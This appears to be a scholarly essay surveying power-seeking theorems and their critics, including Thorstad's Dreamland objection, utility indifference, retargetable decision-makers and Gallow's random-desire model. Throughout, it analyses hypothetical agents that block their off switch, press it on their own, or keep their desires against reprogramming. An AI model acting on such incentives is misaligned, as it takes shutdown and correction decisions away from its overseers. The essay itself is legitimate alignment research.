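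In a real task, the designer doesn't choose the goal set at random. "Coffee delivered" includes the states in which the robot is off and the coffee is on the desk, while "robot running at the desk" includes no off states. We can't infer from the share k/n which of these goals a designer will specify.

### Dreamland

The share k/n also depends on how many states there are and how many of them represent being off. The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection to the counting theorems on this point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

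The Dreamland Problem replaces ∅ with a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can get from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the left or right region. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions, compared with going left or right.

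If the agent can also stay in each dream state, "large enough" means three. One state plays the part of r▷ and the other two play r↘ and r↗. The timing matches as well, because the agent can pass through one dream state before settling in another. (Thorstad also applies the proposition to ordinary shutdown, but there the timing doesn't match.)

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems now face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat is easy to remove, since we could teach agents about Dreamland and they would go there. Alternatively, they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it gives up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. If replacing one off state with a thousand makes no difference to the agent,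 we can't conclude much from there having been only one.

Suppose the reward function is a goal-state indicator, Dreamland has N states, and γ is strictly between 0 and 1. Entering Dreamland is best for N goals, going left or right is best for six, and all three moves tie if the goal is ★. N = 1 gives the original count of one goal for Dreamland and six for left or right. The counts are equal when N = 6, and when N = 100 there are 100 goals for Dreamland and still six for left or right.

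Later work on trained agents also models shutdown as a single absorbing state. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) conclude that an agent avoids shutdown in a new situation for n/(n + 1) of the goals they consider. They get this fraction by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of each of n states to which the agent can keep returning. The 1 in the denominator comes from modelling shutdown as one state.

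But adding dream states doesn't change what any particular robot should do. A robot whose goal is to reach the desk earns nothing in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, so it should still go right. The 100 goals that favor Dreamland are all new, and each is to be in a particular dream state. Teaching agents about Dreamland would therefore remove the threat only if their goals were spread evenly over the states, as the count assumes. It would fail as a safety proposal for the coffee robot, but it works well as a reductio of the step from the count to a forecast, which is how Thorstad uses it.

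Turner seems to accept that a different environment would remove the danger. He describes a *lower stakes alignment scenario* in which an AI and humanity occupy two halves of a universe that can't affect each other. If the AI cares only about what its actions cause, it has no reason to seek power over the humans, even if its goal is bad. But this AI is already confined to its half, whereas Dreamland would have to attract agents whose goals may lie outside it.

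The other horn of the dilemma is less damaging than Thorstad suggests, but it makes the result depend on how we group states. If the agent assigns the same reward to all the dream states, we can treat Dreamland as one block and permute rewards among the block and the remaining states. For indicators, this restores the count of six to one. But nothing in the mathematics requires us to merge only the dream states. If we also merge the three states on the left and the three on the right, the count is two to one. If we distinguish only between "on" and "off", there are two goals and the count is one to one.

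### What could settle the number of states

Turner had answered a similar objection earlier, in *MDPs are not subjective*. Critics said that the "game over" state in Pac-Man might as well be a million states that look alike to us, so the theorems depend on a subjective choice. Turner replied that the agent's design fixes how it encodes observations and actions, for instance as Pac-Man screens and joystick moves, and the rules of the game then determine the MDP. The claim that "game over" is secretly many states is therefore a claim about the encoding, and we can check whether it is true.

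Turner says that if we could write reward functions that distinguished "5 googolplex" variants of the "game over" screen, optimal policies "really would tend to 'die' immediately", because dying would leave so many choices open. He thus accepts the first horn of Thorstad's dilemma for any system whose encoding really contains a Dreamland.

This is a good answer to the objection that anyone can imagine whatever states they like. It is less helpful for predicting what future systems will do, because engineers choose the encoding, possibly for reasons unrelated to shutdown.

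Suppose an engineer adds a status display that cycles through 1,024 readings in a fixed order while the robot is off, and the state encoding includes the reading. The robot cannot control the display. Under average reward, shutdown is now optimal for 1,024 indicator rewards and staying on is optimal for 4, because the robot must be off to reach any of the new states. But the robot collects each of those 1,024 rewards only once every 1,024 steps.

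If we instead draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the display lowers the probability that shutdown is optimal from 23.5% to about 9%. This is because the average of 1,024 draws is almost exactly ½, while a robot that keeps running can pick the best of several outcomes. The display gives the robot no new choices, but it makes shutdown optimal in nearly every case under the first way of counting and in fewer cases under this one.

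POWER handles this case better than the vote among indicators. For a uniformly random goal, a robot that is off has POWER of 1/|S|, with or without the display, where |S| is the total number of states. Adding readings makes it more likely that one of them is the goal, but the robot spends proportionally less time at each, so the two effects cancel. In Dreamland, where the agent can choose which of N states to stay in, POWER is N/|S|. So POWER distinguishes having more choices from merely having more labels. It can't be used to decide whether a choice between two kinds of sheep should count for as much as a choice between the desk and the kitchen.

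That depends on which goals the system might plausibly have. It makes sense to treat two states as separate alternatives if a system with some plausible goal would prefer one to the other. This test separates "off with the coffee delivered" from "off without it", but doesn't separate the 1,024 readings from one another. But applying the test requires knowing something about plausible goals, and counting was appealing because it seemed to require so little of that knowledge.

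### Paying the robot to be off

Instead of adding states, a designer could make being off worth something. Suppose the robot gets a reward of c for every step in ∅, which is one step away, and 1 for every step at a goal that is d steps away, with d at least 1. It can stay at the goal once it gets there. Shutting down is worth γc/(1 − γ) and going to the goal is worth γᵈ/(1 − γ), so the robot prefers shutdown exactly when

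c > γᵈ⁻¹.

With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1 when the goal is one step away, 0.91 at 10 steps, 0.61 at 50, 0.37 at 100 and less than 0.01 at 500. No single value of c therefore makes the robot indifferent at every distance. If the designer chooses c = 0.6, the robot prefers shutdown when the desk is more than 51 steps away, but still has a reason to avoid shutdown on every shorter errand. A single value, c = 1, works at every distance only under average reward, where distance doesn't matter.

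An error in c in either direction causes problems. Thornley's theorem about prevention, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* presents it, also applies in reverse, so an agent that prefers what it expects after the button is pressed will reliably press it. A robot with c = 0.6 might therefore block the switch when the desk is 40 steps away and press it when the desk is 60 steps away, taking the decision away from the people in charge in both cases.

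The obvious fix is to vary the reward for shutting down so that it always matches what the agent gives up, an approach called utility indifference. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a simple version in which the shutdown reward equals the reward the agent would expect to receive once it has reached the state with the button. This makes the agent indifferent to shutdown when it is at the button, but it may still prefer to go there or to stay away.

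For example, suppose one corridor leads past the off switch and another avoids it. If the corridor that avoids the switch is one step longer, the robot takes the other and lets people shut it down. If it is one step shorter, the robot avoids the switch. With γ = 0.99, one step changes the value by about 1%, which is enough to change the robot's choice. Carey points out that avoiding the button may well bring a small benefit, for instance if the agent can use the button's parts or computing resources. He suggests setting the reward for shutdown equal to the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown. In the example, the robot would then receive the same reward at the switch as it would for taking the corridor that avoids it.

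Even a robot whose only goal is to shut down can stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that confuses reward with value, so it treats a useful step towards its goal as rewarding in itself. If the goal is shutdown, moving towards the switch is such a step. Suppose the robot should get a reward of 1, once, for shutting down, but it also counts a reward of 0.1 for every step it spends next to the switch. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it values waiting there forever at 10 and shutting down immediately at 1, so it never turns itself off.

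## Agents that are not optimal but can be retargeted

The counting theorems assume optimal behaviour, so they don't cover an agent that fails to find the best plan, such as a robot that waits forever beside its off switch when its goal is to shut down. Trained systems are unlikely to behave optimally in a complicated environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't depend on optimality. It is enough that changing the agent's goal, or some other input, can change which outcome it brings about. They call a decision procedure with this property retargetable.

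### Ghost, apple and cherry

The paper's main example reduces Pac-Man to three final outcomes. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with an apple or a cherry. Suppose the player assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order and picks the outcome with the highest value. The ghost has the highest value in two of the six possible orders. The table shows the effect of swapping the ghost's value with that of a fruit.

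| Value of ghost, apple, cherry | Player chooses | After swapping ghost and apple | After swapping ghost and cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost | 5, 10, 0: apple | 0, 5, 10: cherry |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost | 0, 10, 5: apple | 5, 0, 10: cherry |

The swaps produce four different utility functions, and the player survives under all four. Survival is therefore best for twice as many members of this orbit as death is.

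To extend the count to players that don't choose the best outcome, let A contain only the ghost and B the two fruits. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the player ends up with an outcome in A when θ is the input to its decision procedure, and define f(B | θ) in the same way. In the table, θ was a utility function, but it can be any input that we can permute. Definition 3.3 calls f simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every permitted θ,

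if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ).

Proposition 3.4 concludes that at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A.

Definition 3.5 strengthens this to n-fold retargetability. For each orbit, we must be able to choose n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every input in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The resulting inputs are still permitted.
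3. Two different permutations never produce the same input, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many members of the orbit then favour B as favour A. To prove this, let m be the number of members that favour A. Applying one of the permutations to all of them gives m different inputs, because a permutation can't turn two inputs into one. By the first two conditions, these are permitted members of the orbit that favour B. By the third, the n permutations produce groups that don't overlap. So at least n × m members favour B. In the table, m and n are both 2, which accounts for the four inputs under which the player survives.

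The third condition prevents double counting. Turner and Tadepalli give an example with utilities 1, 2 and 3 in which this condition fails. The player dies if the values of ghost, apple and cherry are 3-2-1, 2-1-3 or 1-3-2, and survives if they are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 or 3-1-2. Swapping the ghost's value with that of either fruit turns a fatal order into a safe one. But the two swaps together reach each safe order twice, so the ratio of safe to fatal orders is only 1 to 1.

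The input can be something other than a goal, such as the setting of a dial. If a dial with six settings controls a player that runs into the ghost only at setting 1, then swapping setting 1 with each of the others gives a ratio of 5 to 1 in favour of survival. A player that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable from ghost to fruit, because changing the input makes no difference.

The definition is broader than its name suggests. A player that eats the apple whatever its input also counts as retargetable from ghost to fruit, because the condition applies only to inputs that make the player favour the ghost, and there are none.

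These majorities also don't always rank the options consistently. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader described an orbit with three members in which the first option scores 1, 2 and 3, the second scores 3, 1 and 2, and the third scores 2, 3 and 1. The first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each for two of the three members.

### Agents that can't find their goal

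An agent that always reaches its goal state ends up in ∅ only if ∅ is the goal. With d possible outcomes, the agent therefore survives under d − 1 goals and ends up in ∅ under one, a ratio of 9 to 1 if there are ten outcomes.

Now suppose a less capable agent can find only three of the nine survival outcomes. If its goal is one of the other six, it keeps searching until its battery runs out and ends up in ∅. The agent now survives under three goals and shuts down under seven, which are ∅ and the six outcomes it can't find. Swapping ∅ with one of those six doesn't change where the agent ends up.

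The theorem now applies in the opposite direction. We can swap the three goals the agent can find with three that it can't, and then with the other three it can't find. The agent is therefore 2-retargetable from survival to shutdown, which guarantees a ratio of at least 2 to 1. The actual ratio is 7 to 3.

More generally, if the agent can find k of the d − 1 survival outcomes, k goals lead to survival and the other d − k lead to shutdown. With ten outcomes in total, an agent that can find five survival outcomes survives for half of the goals, and one that can find six survives for a majority.

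These numbers also depend on what happens when the agent fails. If the robot runs on mains power and wanders around the building when it can't find its goal, the ratio is 9 to 1 again, but in six of those nine cases the robot stays on without reaching its goal. Counting how often agents survive therefore doesn't distinguish those that survive in order to reach their goal from those that survive because nothing stops them.

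### Which decision rules qualify

Proposition A.11 in the paper establishes the result for a list of decision rules. It assumes a finite set of options, in which B contains n copies of A and the swaps between them leave the whole set unchanged. The agent can use any of these rules:

- Choose the best option, with or without breaking ties at random.
- Choose the worst option.
- Choose each option with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is its expected utility and T is a "temperature". This is called Boltzmann rationality, and a high temperature makes the choice more random.
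- Draw k options at random and choose the best of them.
- Satisfice, which means choosing at random among options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
- Quantilize, which means choosing at random from the top fraction q of options, where all options are equally likely beforehand.

Theorem A.13 covers every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities and on how many options there are, including unusual rules such as choosing the option whose expected utility is closest to 1.

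The proof follows the one for left and right in the eight-state environment, but uses the probability of picking an option instead of the reward the agent can earn. If we move the options and their utilities together, the rule receives the same numbers as before, so it picks each option with the same probability. Swapping A with a copy of A inside B therefore turns any utility function that favours A into one that favours B.

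With several copies, we also need each swap to produce a different utility function. The first copy has a higher probability than any other copy after the first swap, and the second copy does after the second swap, so the two utility functions can't be the same.

This example again has ten outcomes, any of which the agent can bring about. The goal has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. The table compares the probability of shutdown under several rules.

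| Decision rule | Shutdown if the goal is ∅ | Shutdown for any other goal | Goals that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 100% | 0% | 9 of 10 |
| Boltzmann, T = 0.1 | 99.96% | less than 0.01% | 9 of 10 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 23% | 8.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Best of six random draws | 47% | 5.9% | 10 of 10 |
| Random choice from the top half | 20% | 8.9% | 10 of 10 |
| Worst outcome, ties broken at random | 0% | 11% | 10 of 10 |
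| Random outcome | 10% | 10% | 10 of 10 |

Agents that pursue their goal less effectively have a larger majority for survival. A Boltzmann agent with T = 1 stays on 77% of the time even when its goal is to be off, because nine of its ten options involve staying on. The goal has no effect on an agent that picks outcomes at random. The theorem is true of these agents, but we learn little from it about their incentives. The difference between the table's two middle columns is more informative about incentives than the majority is.

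As with optimal policies, part of the majority can consist of ties. Suppose a satisficing Pac-Man player accepts any outcome worth at least 3, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. If the ghost is worth 0, the player survives. If the ghost is worth 5 or 10, one fruit also passes the threshold, and the player is equally likely to die or survive. Survival is therefore more likely than death for two of the six utility functions and equally likely for the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that survival is strictly more likely for two thirds of the functions, but by their own figures the fraction is one third.

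All these rules concern which outcome the agent aims for, and they assume that it gets there. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Similarly, a robot that picks a random room and walks there will usually stay out of the stairwell, but one that takes random steps near the stairs may soon fall down them.

The theorem therefore doesn't require agents to choose well, but it still requires them to carry out their choice. Counting only the options the agent knows how to bring about partly fixes this. The less capable robot knows how to reach ∅ and three survival outcomes. If it has a different utility for each of the ten outcomes and picks the best of the four it can reach, it chooses ∅ in a quarter of the orderings and survival in the other three quarters.

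When the same robot had a single goal, seven of the ten possible goals led to shutdown and three did not. For six of the ten, none of the four outcomes the robot can reach achieves the goal, so it shuts down because its battery is flat. Limited competence therefore matters most for goals that give the agent no second-best outcome to aim for.

The assumption that all options are equally likely beforehand matters for quantilizers. Researchers have proposed quantilizing as a milder alternative to maximizing, usually with plans drawn from a distribution that people consider safe. Suppose this distribution assigns 91% to shutdown (∅) and 1% to each of the nine other outcomes, and the agent picks from the top half. If its goal is one of the nine, it reaches that goal 2% of the time and shuts down about 90% of the time. Shutdown is therefore more likely than survival whichever of the ten outcomes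 is the goal. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to unequal distributions, but only where every option in B is at least as likely beforehand as every option in A.

### At least three quarters of every orbit

The theorem for optimal agents guaranteed only that avoiding ∅ was optimal for at least half of every orbit. Turner and colleagues had suspected that this majority would grow with the number of options, so that if going right led to 500 times as many options as going left, going right would be optimal at least 500 times as often. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for average reward, provided the larger set contains 500 copies of the smaller one in the exact sense described earlier.

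In the eight-state environment, the agent can stay forever at ∅, ℓ↙, r↘ or r↗. Swapping ∅ with each of the other three gives n = 3. In each orbit, the reward functions for which avoiding ∅ is strictly better therefore outnumber those for which shutting down is strictly better by at least three to one. Avoiding ∅ is also optimal when the two are equal, so it is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit.

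For goal-state indicators, the result is better than this bound. Shutdown is strictly better only when ∅ is the goal, so avoiding ∅ is optimal for seven of the eight indicators.

Other orbits reach the bound exactly, for example when the eight states have the rewards 0, −1, −10, −100 and so on down to −1,000,000. Alternating between ℓ↙ and ℓ↖ is then never the only way to beat ∅, because an agent that alternates between a good state and a much worse one has a poor average reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal exactly when ∅ has the highest reward of the four states where the agent can stay, which happens in a quarter of the orbit. So no general bound for this environment can be higher than three quarters.

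The theorem gives only ratios of a whole number to 1. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the ratio for three resting places against two is 3 to 2. They also suggest, without calculating the figure, that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's largest example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. Rewards are so rare that learning algorithms struggled with it for years. The example shows how much depends on what the agent's input can change.

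The player starts on a platform and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose each action has its own reward and the player takes the action with the highest reward. Swapping the reward for down with each of the other four shows that, across the possible ways to assign these rewards, the player chooses another action at least four times as often as down.

The same ratio holds for a simple learner that tries actions for 100 rounds and then settles on the one that gave the highest reward. In each round it explores with probability ε, and the chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. The proof treats this chance as close to zero, so ε can't be too small. The bound is about 8% when ε = 0.1, but 78% when ε = 0.01, which is too high to guarantee that the learner usually finds the best action.

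Suppose the player dies unless it goes down. If it chooses by the reward of its first action, it tends not to go down, so it tends to die. If it chooses by where it ends up, it tends to go down, because most of the places it could end up require it to be alive. Both kinds of player are retargetable, the first over actions and the second over outcomes. The theorem therefore gives opposite predictions for the same situation, and we need to know what the agent's reward depends on to tell which applies.

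Turner and Tadepalli treat the screen after 1,000 steps as the outcome. Any screen can have any reward, and the player brings about the screen with the highest reward. The screens that are possible only if the player has left the first room outnumber the others because they include other rooms, items and scores. If there are n times as many (rounded down to a whole number), the player leaves the room at least n times as often as it stays. This still holds if the player can leave and come back, since that can only raise the number of cases in which it leaves. Turner and Tadepalli fully prove the step from screens to behaviour, but they argue for the difference in numbers without counting the screens.

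A designer is unlikely to set a separate reward for each screen, so a more realistic version bases the reward only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player has at the end, with one weight for each type of item. The player can get only a key inside the first room, but if it leaves, it can end up with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. Swapping the weight of a key with each of the other three gives a ratio of at least 3 to 1 in favor of leaving, again for a player that always finds the best result.

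Learning algorithms may not find it. The deep Q-network (DQN), an influential algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published experiments with the game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached even the first key, which the player needs to open a door. DQN would therefore receive zero reward throughout training whatever the prices were, and would learn the same behaviour in each case. The player that always runs into the ghost is also unaffected by the prices, but DQN is unaffected because it fails to explore.

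An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would do better, and could finish with a key, a sword or both. Turner and Tadepalli assume that all items have different positive values, and argue that if such an algorithm stays in the first room, a key must be worth more than a sword. Swapping the two values then makes it leave to get the sword. But since the player can have both items, a perfect maximizer would leave the room at any positive values, so the swap matters only for a learner that settles for one item.

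The definition excludes a reward of zero for everything because permuting equal rewards changes nothing. If an algorithm stays in the first room when it receives no reward, swapping rewards cannot make it leave, so including this one case would be enough for the algorithm to violate the definition.

Go-Explore, a later algorithm built to explore games with rare rewards, is probably even more retargetable, because it can discover many more combinations of items and remember how to reach them. No proof or new experiment supports this judgement.

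Turner and Tadepalli make the same point with two goal-state indicators. If the reward is 1 in the initial state and 0 elsewhere, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If we move the 1 to the state at the end of the game, the algorithm must get through the whole temple before it receives any reward. They wrote in 2022 that most algorithms of the time couldn't do this, so moving the reward wouldn't retarget them, though an algorithm that explored enough would learn both tasks.

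From such cases, they speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would, for most reward functions, produce agents that tend to seek power. This prediction also assumes that different rewards in training give agents different internal goals, an assumption they label as speculation.

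Turner and Tadepalli make a related conjecture about procedures that improve over time, such as value iteration, which computes an optimal policy through repeated updates. They expect that, under "rather mild conditions", if the final procedure favours B for most inputs, the unfinished one will too after enough steps. Those conditions would have to deal with ties. For example, seven of the eight members were tied in the eight-state orbit with one bad state, and an unfinished procedure with a slight bias towards ∅ could shut down in all seven.

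Turner and Tadepalli list three kinds of case in which their results either don't apply or are no cause for concern. First, an agent's goals may agree with human interests. For example, people may want a robot mapmaker to protect itself from being switched off. The theorem still holds for that robot, but its tendency to stay on is harmless. Second, an agent's decisions may not be retargetable at all. Third, they may be retargetable only over actions, like those of the player that chooses its first move by the reward for that move. Turner and Tadepalli consider the third kind of agent less worrying but also less useful, since changing its rewards changes what it does next without directing it to a distant result.

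## Whether a count over goals tells us about an assigned task

Someone who sends a robot for coffee doesn't pick that goal at random from eight states. The counting theorems give every permutation of a reward function the same weight, including those that reward the robot for standing in a doorway. To use such a count to predict what a robot with an assigned task will do, we need a reason to think the goals people assign resemble the goals counted.

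Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that, with no prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But there is prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The weights matter a great deal in the eight-state environment. With discounting and a single goal state, shutdown is strictly better only if the goal is ∅, so the probability of this equals the probability that designers choose ∅. That probability is 12.5% if they choose all eight states equally often, 0 for a firm that builds only coffee robots, and 90% for a firm that gives 90% of its robots the task of powering down. The count over goals is six to one against shutdown in all three cases.

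Turner and colleagues also write that their results apply to individual reward functions, which is easy to misread. If we know that an agent's reward function is e_∅, that agent should still shut down. The theorem applies to e_∅, but we learn from it only about the other members of the orbit.

### Values an agent could have had

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so facts about what it would do under permuted values are "motivationally inert". In his example, an agent in the eight-state environment values ∅ at 3, the two inner states on the left at 2, the two inner states on the right at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. It would go right if we swapped the values of ∅ and r↗, but it doesn't have the swapped values.

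There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers. Under average reward, running is strictly better in 1,210 of them, shutdown is strictly better in 321, and the two tie in 149. Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to argue from such a count that there is cause for worry is to call the agent lucky. On this argument, a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the other arrangements, so if people train many such agents, many will avoid shutdown.

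He doubts that the word "easily" is justified. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, a crime ranks highest in 18 of the 24 ways to assign his values to the four acts, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one than before.

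A defender of the count can reply that it is only a starting point, which other evidence may outweigh. For Thorstad's agent, that evidence needn't be strong. If training makes each arrangement that favours shutdown four times as likely as each of the others, shutdown becomes more likely to be strictly better than running. Where the count is 500 to one, training has to make each of the rarer arrangements 500 times as likely as each of the others to offset the count.

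The main question is whether a learning process becomes less reliable as the number of bad arrangements grows. The number of possible crimes mostly doesn't make people less reliable at learning to avoid them, because a general aversion to hurting others also covers crimes they have never thought of. Whether training gives a machine a similarly general disposition about shutdown is an empirical question, and the size of the orbit doesn't help answer it.

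Thorstad's agent, however, starts with values that favour shutdown, whereas the coffee robot's reward at ∅ is 0 even before any permutation. His objection blocks a forecast about agents in general, but it gives us no reason to worry less about this robot.

### Staying on and taking over

Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some aim so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is mostly useful as a reply to people who say we could switch a dangerous system off. That reply presupposes that the system is dangerous for some other reason.

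Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad considers two arguments for this and finds both incomplete. The first is that an agent must take resources to keep its options open. But disempowering people might also reduce its options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. The second starts from the fact that optimal agents tend to seek POWER. But having POWER only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could use it to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

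He also notes that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The coffee robot as modelled so far is rewarded only for reaching its goal state, so it has no such other concerns and the comparison fails. But a small addition to the reward could change its behaviour. Suppose the robot is 10 steps from the desk, gets a reward of 1 on arrival, has γ = 0.99 and faces a 10% risk of shutdown on the way. Blocking the switch takes two extra steps and raises its expected reward by about 0.07. An immediate penalty of 0.08 for blocking the switch would stop it, provided the designer had foreseen that way of blocking it.

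Thorstad seems right that avoiding shutdown doesn't amount to disempowering humanity. But a robot that blocks its off switch does take away people's power to control it. If switching it off is their main remedy when something else goes wrong, that loss matters even if the robot never seeks anything beyond the coffee.

### Desires drawn at random

Another option is to take the idea of an unknown goal literally and draw the goal from a probability distribution, as Gallow does in *Instrumental Divergence* for an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. His model has finitely many "worlds", each a complete way things could turn out, and represents Sia's desires by giving each world a number. She picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each world is if she performs that act.

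Each world's number is random and independent of the others. The numbers all have the same expected value, and each is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Gallow also lets the worlds include Sia's own choice, so she can have desires about her actions as well as their results.

In a one-off decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, they needn't all be equally likely to come out on top. If the numbers also follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to

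√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it may lead to. This is 1 for an act that leads to one world for certain and 0.1 for an act that leads to any of 100 worlds with equal probability. Averaging over 100 worlds mixes good with bad and gives a middling result, whereas a single world can be excellent or terrible. The more certain act is therefore more often the best (and more often the worst).

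To see how large this bias is, suppose Sia has three options. One has a certain outcome, and each of the other two leads to one of 100 equally likely worlds. She picks the certain option about 48% of the time and each of the others about 26%. If the certain option is shutting down, the bias favours shutdown. Gallow himself raises this possibility, since a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying.

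The bias depends on assuming that how much Sia values one world is unrelated to how much she values similar worlds. If she cares only about coffee, and coffee arrives in all 100 of the worlds an act may lead to, she values those worlds equally, so averaging their values gives the same value as any one of them.

He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. If the values she assigns to the three possible results come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better with probability ⅔. That could give her a reason to resist being shut down for reprogramming.

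A bias towards having more choices later appears when decisions come in sequence. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, and no uncertainty about what each plan brings, only one of the ten plans takes the first prize, so she waits on the first day 90% of the time. This bias is substantial, but it is consistent with the result about pairs of acts, because any particular plan for waiting is as likely to beat the first prize as to lose to it, and there are nine such plans. Most of the disagreement between Gallow's results and the counting theorems disappears once we distinguish comparing the first prize with one waiting plan from comparing it with all nine.

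However, having more choices doesn't always help an agent survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and face the same decision again if she survives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, there are 11 plans, and ten of them begin with roulette. A Sia who is equally likely to adopt any plan will therefore probably pull the trigger, although playing every round gives her only a 16% chance of survival. A robot whose one goal requires it to be running after the game would take the safe option immediately.

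Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. This seems fair for his model, but the model describes an agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He proves that in a decision among three acts, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. By contrast, a robot with the reward e_g that still has a chance of reaching its goal chooses certain shutdown with probability 0.

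### What can be predicted without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis and tries to find the most general true version of it. His agents move through a decision tree with finitely many possible outcomes and maximize expected utility. He assumes three things about the distribution their utilities come from: permuting utilities among outcomes does not change the probabilities, no range of utility functions has probability zero, and total indifference has probability zero.

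Suppose an agent must choose between two situations, and some measure ranks the first higher. Tarsney calls the measure:

- weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation
- strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it
- absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution that meets his assumptions.

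He then defines power by the "lotteries", or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent's greater power there is strictly convergent. It is absolutely convergent if the agent can take any lottery from the weaker situation and shift its probabilities slightly in every direction, because the agent can then make whatever it prefers slightly more likely. Two further definitions allow outcomes to be relabelled, as the orbits do. Power is weakly convergent if one situation contains a relabelled copy of another's lotteries, and strictly convergent if the agent can also shift the probabilities of any lottery in that copy slightly in every direction.

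The absolute result deserves more attention here than the others because it holds for each utility function separately, apart from total indifference, so the equal-weighting objection doesn't apply to it. Tarsney applies the result to survival. A dead agent can only "do nothing", while a living one can usually do nothing as well and also nudge events one way or another. This argument works only if doing nothing while alive has the same consequences as being dead. It also fails if being off is itself one of the outcomes, because the agent would have to be able to shift probabilities in every direction, and it can't raise the probability of a certain shutdown above 100%.

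Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict choices in this way. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the other nine with equal probability. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

| What the agent values | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
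|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers to rule out the bad one, and an agent that likes only one outcome prefers to make that one more likely. Both patterns are compatible with treating all outcomes alike, and distributions that meet Tarsney's assumptions can come as close to either as we like. Without knowing which kind of agent we have, we can't say which situation it is more likely to choose.

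Agents with goal-state rewards are hard to please, since only the goal state rewards them. Knowing this about an agent is enough to settle the example, even without knowing which state is its goal. So knowing the form of a goal can help even when its content is unknown.

Tarsney argues that the gap in the ranking matters less for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better than absolute power, and slightly less power gives it only slightly less expected utility. He expects convergence to be much less useful for prediction in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things.

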